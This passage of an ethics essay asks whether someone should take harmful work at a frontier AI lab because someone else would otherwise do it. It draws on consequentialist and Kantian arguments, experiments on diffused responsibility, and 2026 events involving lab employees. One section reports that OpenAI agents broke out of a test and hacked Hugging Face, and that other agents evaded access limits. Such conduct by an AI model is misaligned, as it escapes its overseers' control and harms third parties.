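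George could adopt a narrower maxim, such as "I will do harmful work only when the person who would otherwise do it would do more harm." Suppose all the candidates for a job follow this maxim, know that the others do too, and agree on who would do more harm. The most harmful candidate refuses because nobody worse would take his place. The second most harmful knows this, so she refuses too, and the same reasoning applies to everyone down to the least harmful candidate, so nobody takes the job. This maxim would therefore close a weapons laboratory that the first could keep fully staffed.

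The second result depends on the candidates agreeing about who is worse. Two AI labs that each sincerely believe the other is less careful could both follow George's maxim and keep building.

George's rival isn't following the maxim, because he is keen on the work. A Kantian could reply that the test is meant to find out whether George is making an exception for himself, not to predict what the rival will do. George isn't making an exception if he would let anyone in his position do the same. But she would insist on testing the maxim George really acts on. If he would take the job whoever was next in line, his rival's zeal isn't part of that maxim.

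### Rules with exceptions

The generalization argument is based on results rather than on what a person could will. On this argument, nobody should do something if it would be bad for everyone to do it. If every chemist accepted weapons work, the world would have more weapons, so George should refuse. But the same reasoning would make it wrong to become a chemist, since nobody would grow food if everyone did, and becoming a chemist obviously isn't wrong. The description of the act must therefore include some circumstances, such as there being plenty of farmers already, and George can then ask for his own circumstances to be included too.

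As Regan explains in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), the philosopher David Lyons argued that the generalization argument and act-utilitarianism always give the same verdicts. A standard example is walking across a lawn. The grass would die if everyone did it, but it would survive if everyone did it only when hardly anyone else was doing it. Described this way, the shortcut is harmless, as an act-utilitarian would already have said. George's act would be described as "taking a weapons job when a more zealous man is certain to take it otherwise", and nothing bad follows if everyone in exactly that position accepts.

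Rule consequentialists hold that an act is right if it follows the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them. "Refuse harmful work" is a better rule than "refuse harmful work unless someone else would do it", because the second could leave every harmful job filled. But "refuse harmful work unless your replacement would do more harm" looks at least as good as the simple rule. If everyone follows it and agrees about who would do more harm, nobody does the work, and if a few zealots ignore it, people like George can take the job to limit the damage.

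In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, Smart uses Lyons's point to argue that such improvements never stop. Whenever breaking a rule would have the best results, a rule consequentialist has a reason to write that exception into the rule. After enough exceptions, the rule just requires people to do whatever has the best results each time, and the theory ends up judging single acts.

A rule consequentialist can resist the collapse by pointing out that people have to learn rules and apply them under temptation, so a short rule may work better than a long one with a clause for every case. She might then allow only one exception, for preventing disasters, which would rarely apply in an ordinary job. At a frontier lab, though, nearly everyone who takes the danger seriously could appeal to it, including an executive who thinks a rival company would be more reckless and a researcher who hopes to restrain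 the executive.

Williams blamed harmful copying on people who wrongly think they are in the same situation as the person they copy. That mistake is easy to make when they can see what she does but not the maxim she acts on. Suppose a well-known safety researcher takes a capabilities post because she has good evidence that the runner-up is dangerous. Her former students may learn only that a worried person can take such a post, and so may adopt the broad maxim even though she acted on the narrow one.

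Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, objects that neither the generalization argument nor rule consequentialism fits well with the idea that an act's rightness should depend on its own consequences. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) adds that if everyone else is certain to do harm whatever you do, it is pointless to "cooperate" alone, and the fault lies with them rather than with your moral theory. On this view, consequentialism has a problem only if people who successfully follow it can together bring about a bad result.

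### Two careful researchers

Regan shows that they can. In his example, two people called Whiff and Poof each have a button, and neither can influence what the other does. The outcome is worth 10 units if both push, 6 if neither does, and nothing if only one does.

Suppose two careful researchers are in the same position, and a lab wants them to lead a dangerous project together. If both refuse, the lab drops the project. If both accept, they run it about as safely as anyone could. If only one accepts, the lab goes ahead and gives her a reckless co-leader she can't control.

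| | Second researcher refuses | Second researcher accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First researcher refuses** | 10 | 0 |
| **First researcher accepts** | 0 | 6 |

If both accept, each is doing the best she can given the other's choice, since the total would fall from 6 to 0 if she alone refused. Both have done what act-utilitarianism requires, but they would have had 10 units if both had refused. Refusing together also meets the theory's requirements, so Regan calls the theory indeterminate. A group can get the best result only if every member satisfies act-utilitarianism, but that isn't enough to guarantee it.

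It may seem obvious that both researchers should refuse. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that rational people of goodwill who understood such a situation would choose the combination of actions with the highest value. Regan doesn't deny that it's obvious, but he denies that act-utilitarianism makes it so. If the other researcher accepts, for whatever reason, act-utilitarianism requires you to accept too.

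Each researcher could reasonably refuse even while thinking it more likely than not that the other would accept. If q is the chance that the other refuses, refusing is worth 10q on average and accepting is worth 6(1 − q), so refusing is better whenever q is above 0.375.

The example also counts against Lyons. If both researchers accept, he can describe each as "accepting when the other accepts", and neither seems to have made a mistake. But describing it that way holds the other's acceptance fixed, when the two researchers could have changed their choices together.

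A rule of refusing doesn't solve the problem, because it gives 10 if both researchers follow it but 0 if only one does. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* notes that rule-based and collective forms of consequentialism fail in this way when only one person follows them. In Regan's own theory, you first find out who else is willing and able to co-operate in producing the best results, then do your part in the best plan for that group, given how people outside it will behave. If the other researcher will co-operate, you both refuse, but if she will accept regardless of what you do, you accept too.

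The best plan may also give similar people different jobs. In another of Regan's examples, the outcome is worth 3 if both people push, 4 if exactly one does and nothing if neither does. If they each asked what would happen if everyone did the same, they would both push and get only 3. Similarly, the best plan for people worried about AI might put some in labs and others in government, even if their talents and convictions were identical.

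Regan's theory doesn't help George much. His rival wants the job and won't co-operate, so unless other chemists would join George in some better plan, he has no one to co-operate with and should accept. The AI researcher's rival, by contrast, may share her worries about AI, and a friend may be telling him that she will take the job if he doesn't. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our “Best”?*, points out that other people are moral reasoners too, so what they think they ought to do partly determines what options you have.

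### A hundred candidates

Hiring usually involves more than two people. Suppose a lab has 60 harmful posts and 100 qualified candidates, including the researcher. Each of the other 99 independently has a 40% chance of refusing. Her refusal leaves one more post empty if 59 or fewer of them accept, which has a probability of about 51%.

Now suppose the posts all belong to one project that needs a full team of 60 to run. Her refusal then stops the project only if exactly 59 of the others accept. The chance of that is about 8%.

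| Chance that each of the others refuses | Chance that her refusal leaves one more post empty | Chance that her refusal stops a project that needs all 60 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | Practically nil | Practically nil |
| 0.3 | 2% | 0.7% |
| 0.4 | 51% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 1% |

If the others refuse 10% of the time, about 89 of them accept on average, and the chance that fewer than 60 accept is less than one in a hundred trillion, so her friend is right that someone else will do it. If they refuse 40% of the time, he is wrong about half the time. At 50%, her refusal almost always leaves a post empty but seldom changes whether the project runs, because it would probably have failed anyway.

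The replaceability claim therefore depends on how many people believe it. In the earlier estimate, p is the chance that a replacement takes the post. It is close to 1 when the other candidates refuse at a rate of 0.1, but about 0.49 when the rate is 0.4. With George's illustrative numbers, that change lowers D from +5 to just below zero, so at the higher rate he should refuse, although neither he nor his rival has changed. No single candidate can raise the refusal rate from 0.1 to 0.4, but if most of them accept because they think refusing is useless, they keep the rate low and so make refusing useless.

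An 8% chance may be enough to matter. Kagan argues that small chances of preventing large harms are often reason enough to act. In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens for every 25 he sells. Most purchases make no difference to how many chickens suffer. But if the day's sales come to an exact multiple of 25, one purchase fewer would have spared a whole crate. A customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of buying on such a day, so the expected harm of her purchase is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken's suffering.

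If the project that needs 60 people would do 600 units of harm, then at a refusal rate of 0.4 the researcher prevents nearly 50 units in expectation by refusing, about five times an equal share of 10 units. At a refusal rate of 0.1 she prevents practically nothing. Kagan accepts results like this. In his chicken example, if the customer somehow knew that the shop would sell exactly 66 other chickens that day, she would know that hers couldn't trigger a new order, and a consequentialist would have no objection to her buying it, side effects aside.

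*Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes Mark Budolfson's argument that knowing about the buffers in a supply chain can make a buyer confident that she is far from any threshold. The researcher may well know something similar, since a long list of qualified applicants is also a buffer. Kagan's argument then gives her hardly any reason to refuse a post that many others could fill.

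Julia Nefsky has been Kagan's main critic on this question. In a summary of her work in *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky (2016) says that some acts have no chance of making a difference, and that others have a chance so tiny that it is practically zero. Kagan thinks there must always be a threshold. If a torture victim says he feels no pain when nobody has turned a switch, but says he is in pain after a thousand people have, then his answer must change at some particular switch. Nefsky replies that a harm may have no sharp starting point. For example, there may be no exact number of fish that a lake must lose before its stock can't recover. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) judges that Nefsky found serious flaws in Kagan's argument but didn't show that his conclusion was false, and argues that the best theories of vagueness do imply a threshold.

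Nefsky has another objection, which doesn't depend on vagueness. *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* compares Ms. Lavish, who drives her SUV for fun most Sundays, with Ms. Green, who hardly ever drives except for an occasional trip to the woods to hike. If one of Lavish's drives and one of Green's produce the same emissions and the same pleasure, they have the same expected value. The expected-value argument must then allow both drives or forbid both, and Nefsky finds either answer implausible.

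This seems less worrying for jobs. If two researchers would do the same harm in the same post, it isn't strange to give them the same advice, even if one has spent ten years on safety and the other ten years making models more capable. We can still think better of the first one's career. Nefsky's point about tiny chances is more serious, because it leaves the researcher without a reason to refuse just when the most people are waiting to take the job.

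Nefsky doesn't think a Kantian can escape either. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, she argues that appeals to fairness or to taking part run into trouble unless your act could help bring about the outcome. That demand is fair if the researcher refuses in order to prevent a catastrophe, but it has less force if she refuses because she would be doing the harm herself, as Franz did even though Hans was available.

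### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

If no single refusal changes much, people can try to act together. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace the work deliberately.

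Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers don't all want to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the statement calls only for the ability to slow down if necessary. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned approach to a panicked one.

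John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In Regan's case this could be nearly enough, because two careful researchers who each knew the other would refuse would have no reason to accept. Staff had the same idea in another letter, described in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. They accused officials of trying to divide the companies over military uses of AI, and added, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

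But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better for itself by carrying on, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. Knowing that a rival would like to slow down doesn't help, because a lab would gain by racing ahead while its rival slowed. The labs would need an agreement that somebody could check and enforce. Worried researchers may be in something like Regan's case while their employers are in something closer to a prisoner's dilemma. That would explain why the signers wanted governance tools as well as a public list of names.

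The list is also less informative than it could be. According to a copy that akrolsmir (2026) posted online as *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the first 1,134 signers were anonymous, so their colleagues can't tell who they are. Signing the statement also didn't commit anyone to refusing or leaving a job. A researcher deciding about an offer would learn more from a conditional pledge, such as "I will turn down this kind of work if at least half of the people qualified for it do the same."

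At first, the call mostly drew endorsements. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it agreed that the world might need to pace AI development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and that Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement". Neither company committed itself to slowing down in those statements. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond. By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed, according to the blogger Simon Willison.

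The day after publication, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, Axios reported. Altman's involvement doesn't show that the request is insincere, though a sceptic could take it to mean that the letter suits the companies, whose staff can ask the government to solve the problem and keep working in the meantime. A company that really is caught in a prisoner's dilemma would also want outside help.

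Nefsky doubts that one ordinary signature on a petition will change a government's decision, any more than one car journey changes the climate. A signature may matter more to the signer's colleagues, who have some idea of who she is and are deciding what to do themselves. Similarly, on a smaller scale, a researcher with a lab offer could find out who the other candidates are and whether any of them would refuse if she did.

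## Testing the claim that you would moderate the lab from inside

If the other candidates won't refuse with her, the researcher may decide she can do more good by joining, because she would argue for slower releases and better tests and make the lab a little safer. She would have to do her job well and also change what other people decide, whereas George wouldn't have to persuade anybody.

### The lesser-evil argument

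Her argument has three premises:

1. The lab will build dangerous AI whether or not she joins.
2. From inside, she can make what the lab does less harmful.
3. The harm she prevents in this way is greater than the harm her own work adds.

The first two premises are in tension. If nobody's refusal could change the lab's course, it is odd to expect one employee's objections to change it. Both premises can still be true if the company is determined to build a model but open to argument about how to test it or when to sell it. In that case, she should expect to influence the tests and the sale date, but not whether the model is built.

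People seldom put numbers on the third premise. Suppose, using invented figures, that her work adds 5 units of harm during her time at the lab, and that she once gets a real say in a decision with 100 units at stake. If her objection has a 1 in 50 chance of changing the decision, she prevents 2 units on average and adds 5, so the premise is false. She would need a chance better than 1 in 20. Ten such decisions at 1 in 50 would also be enough, but her colleagues may listen less each time.

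The harm from her work is also almost certain and comes early, while the decision she hopes to influence may be years away. If she quits before then, as people who disagree with a company's mission often do, she will only have helped the lab. And if her replacement would have raised the same objections, the lab would be moderated just as much without her.

### Arendt on choosing the lesser evil

Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had fled Nazi Germany, attacked this kind of argument in *Personal Responsibility under Dictatorship* (1964). She was answering officials of the Nazi regime who later said they had stayed to prevent something worse. They argued that only insiders could soften the regime's measures and help a few of its victims, and that people who withdrew had thought only of their own souls. Glover makes much the same complaint about people who want to keep their hands clean.

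Arendt answers that people who choose a lesser evil soon forget that they chose an evil. The persecution of the Jews went forward in steps, and at each step people reasoned that refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible. Reasoning this way, they had no point at which to stop, because they could always imagine something worse than the next step.

She also points out that the regime couldn't have functioned without these officials' expertise. Staying might have made sense for people plotting to overthrow Hitler, since that had to be done from within, but most of the officials who used the excuse hadn't been part of any plot.

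Her comparison fails for a frontier lab. A lab is a lawful company that isn't trying to kill anyone, and much of what its products do is useful. Someone who works on its security or tests its models may prevent harm without taking part in a crime. Courts, journalists and legislators can also restrain a lab from outside, so its employees aren't the only people who can moderate it.

Employees can also object or resign without risking their lives, but this difference doesn't help the insider's case. A researcher who keeps quiet to protect her bonus has a much poorer excuse than an official under a dictatorship, who could plead that speaking up was dangerous.

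Arendt's point about steps also applies outside a dictatorship, though. If a researcher accepts each change at her company because the alternative seems slightly worse, she may end up defending a policy that would have made her refuse the job at the start.

### When staying has force

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a declining organisation can leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"). Managers take a complaint more seriously if they think the person making it might leave. But if leaving is very easy, the people who care most go first, and hardly anyone remains to complain. Loyalty can be useful because it keeps the people who care most there long enough to try voice.

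Hirschman gives special attention to organisations whose failures also affect people who have left. Someone who resigns from a government over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it. A researcher who quits a lab likewise faces the same risk from AI as before. This gives her a reason to stay and argue that seems to get stronger as the lab gets worse, so she may never leave.

His example is the officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who privately opposed the Vietnam War. Their colleagues gave them a recognised role as doubters. The doubters felt they had done their duty by speaking, and everyone else felt they had heard both sides. Since the others knew in advance what the doubters would say, they could allow for it and carry on.

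Staying gives an employee influence over the lab if the lab would miss her, believes she might leave, and can't already predict her objections. A junior engineer usually fails the first condition. A senior researcher who has publicly said she will never leave fails the second, even if the lab would miss her.

### Carlsmith's case and Rogero's

Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic is more careful than the usual lesser-evil argument. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't allow any company, including Anthropic, to develop superintelligence with today's knowledge. In his view, the only viable justification for trying is that someone else may do it anyway. He also thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this.

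But he thinks a frontier lab is unusually well placed to do safety research on the most capable models and publish it, show the public how models misbehave, set practices that others copy, and support regulation with the credibility of a company that will have to obey it. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he notes that we should also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

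Carlsmith doesn't rely much on changing executives' minds. He was joining to do a particular piece of work, on terms he had partly settled beforehand. He is wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at great commercial cost, and he wishes he were more confident that it would drop out of the race if that became right. This limits the lesser-evil argument, because a lab may well take cheap precautions without a new recruit, and he trusts the company least to take expensive ones.

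Joe Rogero, whose post on the Effective Altruism Forum advises software engineers never to join a frontier lab, struggles to state a convincing case for steering one from inside. He says that a newcomer would have to win an influential position in a company committed to speed, avoid adopting its outlook, push it against its financial incentives, and survive the backlash long enough to make a difference. If she had an even chance at each step, she would manage all four one time in 16. Rogero thinks that safety-minded people at OpenAI have already tried this and lost. Those who remain have limited goodwill from their managers and must use it carefully to keep their jobs.

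He has more sympathy for the idea that someone should be inside to sound the alarm. But he expects labs to restrict their most sensitive information to senior staff and to move a known whistleblower away from sensitive work, so she would get only one chance. She may also wait too long, because the danger may never become obvious to outsiders at any single moment.

Rogero's four conditions seem right for someone who hopes to change a lab's strategy. They are too strict for someone who protects a model from theft, since she can succeed without winning an argument about strategy. Rogero would reply that most safety work at a lab helps the lab keep scaling up its models, or gives it an excuse to. He and Carlsmith therefore disagree more about what safety work does than about how much an employee can influence her bosses.

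### Google and the Pentagon

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, spent several months of 2026 trying to influence his lab. The Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept contracts for "all lawful use" of their models, and he feared this would include autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) explains that he didn't expect Google to care if a hundred ordinary research engineers resigned, but thought it would care about losing Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. In Hirschman's terms, Turner was looking for the person whose exit would hurt Google most.

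Turner collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition to Dean within a day or two. He also asked Dean to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which was suing the Pentagon after refusing its terms, and Dean signed. Then Turner took vacation days to write a 25-page proposal for a body that would review military contracts. Google's leaders could overrule this body, but all the company's AI staff would learn of it in a yearly report.

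Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, but Turner never received an assessment. More than 600 employees then signed a letter asking Google's chief executive to refuse classified AI work. In late April, the press reported that Google had signed a deal, and Turner resigned. Turner says the contract's limits on weapons and surveillance weren't binding. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* reports that Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

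Turner had some effect. He was responsible for 8 of the 18 DeepMind signatures on the brief, and he quotes a New York Times report saying the brief added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google. He probably made the Pentagon more hesitant, but he didn't stop the deal, and he doesn't claim to have improved its terms.

Turner concludes that people should stop believing in the value of a "seat at the table". Hassabis had one, and Turner can find no binding concession that came of it. He also guesses from the deal's weak terms that Dean never threatened to leave. That is less convincing, because Dean might have made the threat and still failed to get better terms. Dean left Google a few weeks after Turner's essay appeared, though Turner says no public information ties his departure to the deal.

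Turner mentions one counterexample, in which Google withdrew from bidding for a drone contract, apparently because of its own ethics review. Reviewers can object to a drone project because they know what it is for, but if a contract allows all lawful use, they don't know which uses they would be objecting to.

Google's staff had won a larger fight in 2018. IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* reports that roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and that several resigned. Google abandoned the project. Employees very probably caused that outcome, and they used resignations as well as protest from inside. The win lasted about seven years as company policy, until Google removed its promise to avoid weapons and surveillance work from its AI principles in February 2025. Turner knew of only one other person who left over the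 2026 deal.

He also explains why he didn't try to organise senior staff to threaten to leave together. Google could offer a few of them huge bonuses to stay, and the rest would no longer know who was still committed. A union might hold together better. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that DeepMind's British staff launched a bid in May to form what would be the first union at a frontier lab, though only after Google had signed.

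### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI held back several times in 2026. In July, hundreds of its AI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

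The first pause is weak evidence of insiders' influence. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Any company might stop for two weeks after an embarrassment like that, even if nobody on its staff worried about catastrophe.

GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because people inside the company designed tests that found the fault before the public got the model, and they reported the results honestly. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI already faced a Senate inquiry over the July attack. We can't tell whether its executives would have shelved the model without those pressures. Any competent testing team would probably have found the problem too, so no single member can take much of the credit. The case supports taking a job on such a team, provided the researcher would test at least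 as well as her replacement. It gives much less support to taking a capabilities post in the hope of being a good influence.

In November, Axios reported that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought unreleased models were too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* says the report drew on more than two dozen sources and that some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* adds that several feared their executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

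These reports are good evidence that insiders object, but they don't identify a decision that the objections changed. Stopping a release may also do little about the danger the researcher fears most. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and a lab can go on using an unreleased model to help build the next one.

### Anthropic's pledge and Zarkesh's letter

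So many people at Anthropic worry about AI that it should be the best case for moderation from inside. Carlsmith counts the concentration of safety-minded talent there as a reason to hesitate before joining. Yet in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

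Some of its safety staff may have agreed with the change. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Olson quotes a reason that Anthropic gave in June when discussing recursive self-improvement. The company said that slowing down would be good but could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". This is the lesser-evil argument again, here used against one of the restraints that insiders were supposed to provide.

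Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, describes a longer series of steps in a letter to his old colleagues, published at the start of December. He joined in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a team that ran research infrastructure. According to 杨's (2026) summary in *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火*, he joined because he thought the world would be better off if the people building advanced AI understood the risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them.

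As Zarkesh remembers it, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then meant to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and later came to see recursive self-improvement as worth pursuing. He calls the reasoning behind this "competitive altruism". The more certain a company is that it will use its power well, the more it feels obliged to stay ahead, and the harder it finds any precaution that might make it lose the lead. He cites the weakened commitment to pause as an example, and says he saw how far this thinking had shaped his own judgement only after he left.

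His letter also casts doubt on the first premise, that others will race whatever Anthropic does. When OpenAI published data about its training, he says, people at Anthropic tended to see this as a competitive tactic rather than a sincere attempt to cooperate. If OpenAI were serious about safety, Anthropic would have to reconsider whether its own acceleration was doing any good. So its staff have a motive to distrust evidence that might change their minds.

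IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* reports Zarkesh's remark that it is hard to lead by example once you have alienated the people you hoped to influence. It also reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it neglected safety. Their exit gave OpenAI a strong competitor, which may have sped up the race they were worried about.

By his own account, Zarkesh seems to have gone along with the lab more than he moderated it. He worked on its models and infrastructure for nearly two years while its strategy moved in a direction he now thinks was wrong. But he doesn't rule out that others moderated it, and he credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including bringing in outside evaluators and delaying the main training of its next model.

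IT之家 reports that the day after Zarkesh published the letter, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several measures to slow the next model's development. The letter can hardly have caused the training delay, since the delay is already mentioned in it.

An earlier resignation may have had more effect. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic in September to warn that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, and his agreement made it hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

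Within days, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. The timing suggests the two men helped, but Amodei had already signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement in July, so he may have been moving that way without them. According to Fortune (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also favours voluntary slowing and binding rules for every company. People that senior are much harder to replace than an ordinary researcher, and even they mostly ask for limits that would also apply to their rivals.

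Turner told NDTV that both companies should slow down on their own, but he also asked how soon another company that saw no need to stop would come along if they stopped altogether. If one would come along soon, an insider who persuades her own lab to be more careful has done less than she thinks unless other labs follow. She may do more good by getting her lab to support rules that bind every lab.

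### Signs that moderation is working

Before she accepts, the researcher could ask her future team for an example of a decision that changed because somebody objected. A good answer would include what the company had planned, who changed the plan and how much money or time the company lost. If every example is a precaution that a purely commercial company would also have taken, the team isn't moderating the company, though it may still be useful.

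She can also look at what managers offer when staff are worried. Before Google signed its deal, senior managers kept assuring Turner that it wouldn't accept such terms. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, told Bloomberg that the company had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leadership. A company can ask for trust without committing itself to anything, so a binding contract term, or an outside evaluator who is free to publish her findings, is much better evidence, especially if it remains in place the first time a competitor pulls ahead.

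Another sign is how the lab treats internal proposals. Staff at any company lose many arguments, and losing one after a serious hearing doesn't mean they have lost their influence. But if the chief executive wanted a proposal evaluated and the deadline passes without an answer, nobody is really considering it. It also helps to know what happened to the last few people who objected. If they left one after another and their successors now make the same complaints, the lab has probably learned to expect such complaints and discount them, as Johnson's officials did.

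If executives cite the safety team to defend a decision the team opposed, her presence has become cover. She may still be arguing sincerely in private, but the public hears only that the lab employs people like her. Hubinger avoided this by disagreeing publicly. If she can't do the same, or no longer wants to, outsiders will take her employment as approval.

The steps Arendt describes are hard to notice one at a time. After a year, the researcher could compare the lab's safety rules with those in place when she joined, and ask whether she would accept the job under the current ones.

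## Telling a reason from an excuse

By then, though, she would have a salary and a team of friends she might not want to lose. Even before she joins, "someone else will do it anyway" is a convenient belief for her. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of today's AI, has called it the normal excuse. Sociologists and psychologists have long studied how people talk themselves into acts they would otherwise condemn, and economists have tested this particular argument in experiments.

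### How people excuse themselves

In *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza asked why young delinquents often felt guilty and admired honest people. They concluded that most delinquents accept the ordinary rules but have learned justifications for breaking them on particular occasions. A delinquent may say that he couldn't help it, that nobody really got hurt, that the victim deserved it, that his accusers are hypocrites, or that he owed it to his friends. Sykes and Matza thought he often accepts the justification before he acts, so it helps make the act possible. This is hard to verify because researchers usually hear the justification after the act.

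The replaceability claim is mainly a way of denying that anyone got hurt. George could say that the weapons will arrive on schedule whoever works on them, so nobody is worse off because of him. The older chemist also appeals to loyalty when he brings up George's family. A researcher who dismisses the labs' critics as people who couldn't get hired there is calling her accusers hypocrites.

The psychologist Albert Bandura gave a longer list in his theory of moral disengagement. He thought people usually keep to their standards because they would feel bad about breaking them, and he described eight ways of switching that feeling off. People can give a harmful act a worthy purpose, call it by a milder name, or compare it with something worse. They can shift responsibility to their superiors or spread it across a group. They can play down the effects, think of the victims as less than human, or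 blame the victims for what happens.

Saying "it will happen anyway" plays down the effects of taking the job, and saying "the other man is keener" compares it with something worse. But we can't use Bandura's list to judge whether a justification is good. If Jim shoots one captive to save nineteen, he justifies the killing by its worthy purpose and by comparing it with something worse, yet Williams thinks he is probably right to shoot.

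John Darley and Bibb Latané studied diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could act instead. For *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), they had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms and played a recording of one speaker apparently having a seizure. Of the students who believed that nobody else could hear him, 85% went for help before his voice cut out, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others were listening.

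Darley and Latané's students could each expect somebody else to help, whereas George's friend tells him that somebody else will do the harm. A single student could also have ended the emergency by going for help, but George can't stop the weapons research by refusing the job. The bystander's mistake is closer to that of a researcher who turns down a safety post because she assumes plenty of others will do the work.

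### Mice and money

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people money to let a healthy young mouse be killed. Some decided alone, while others bargained in a market over how to split €20, with a mouse killed for each deal. Of the people deciding alone, 45.9% were willing to have the mouse killed for €10, compared with 75.9% in the market.

Economists disagree about what caused the difference. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, got the same main result but pointed out that the traders had repeated chances to kill a mouse, while the people deciding alone had only one. When both groups had repeated chances, the difference disappeared. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, also gave both groups the same number of chances, using charity donations instead of mice, and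 still found a difference. Over four rounds, 89% of traders and 59% of people deciding alone cancelled a donation at least once for no more than it was worth. They hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

The mouse market isn't a very good test of the replaceability claim. Each trader could make only one deal, so traders who refused could still reduce the number of mice that died.

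In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested the claim more directly. In their experiment, 124 people each decided alone whether to take €10 and have one mouse killed. Another 128 decided in groups of eight, each with eight mice. Only those who agreed to the killing got €10, and one person's agreement was enough to kill all eight mice. Among people deciding alone, 46.0% agreed, compared with 58.6% in the groups. All the mice in the 16 groups died.

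People were much more likely to agree if they thought somebody else in their group would. Still, among those certain that refusing would save no mice, 17.9% refused. They may have thought, like Franz's critics, that it matters who does the killing.

Falk and colleagues estimate that only 8.9% of these people would have killed eight mice if each had been deciding alone. This figure comes from a statistical model, and nobody tested it directly. If it is roughly right, the groups killed mice that about nine in ten of their members would have spared on their own.

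They then repeated the experiment with a charity for children with cancer. Each person could take €10 or give it up so that the charity received €15. In the groups of eight, the charity received €120 if everyone gave up the money, and otherwise got nothing. In some groups the members all decided at once, while in others they decided in turn, knowing what the earlier ones had done. Everyone in the groups and most of those deciding alone then unexpectedly got a second try.

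| How people decided | Took the money, first round | Took the money, second round |
| --- | --- | --- |
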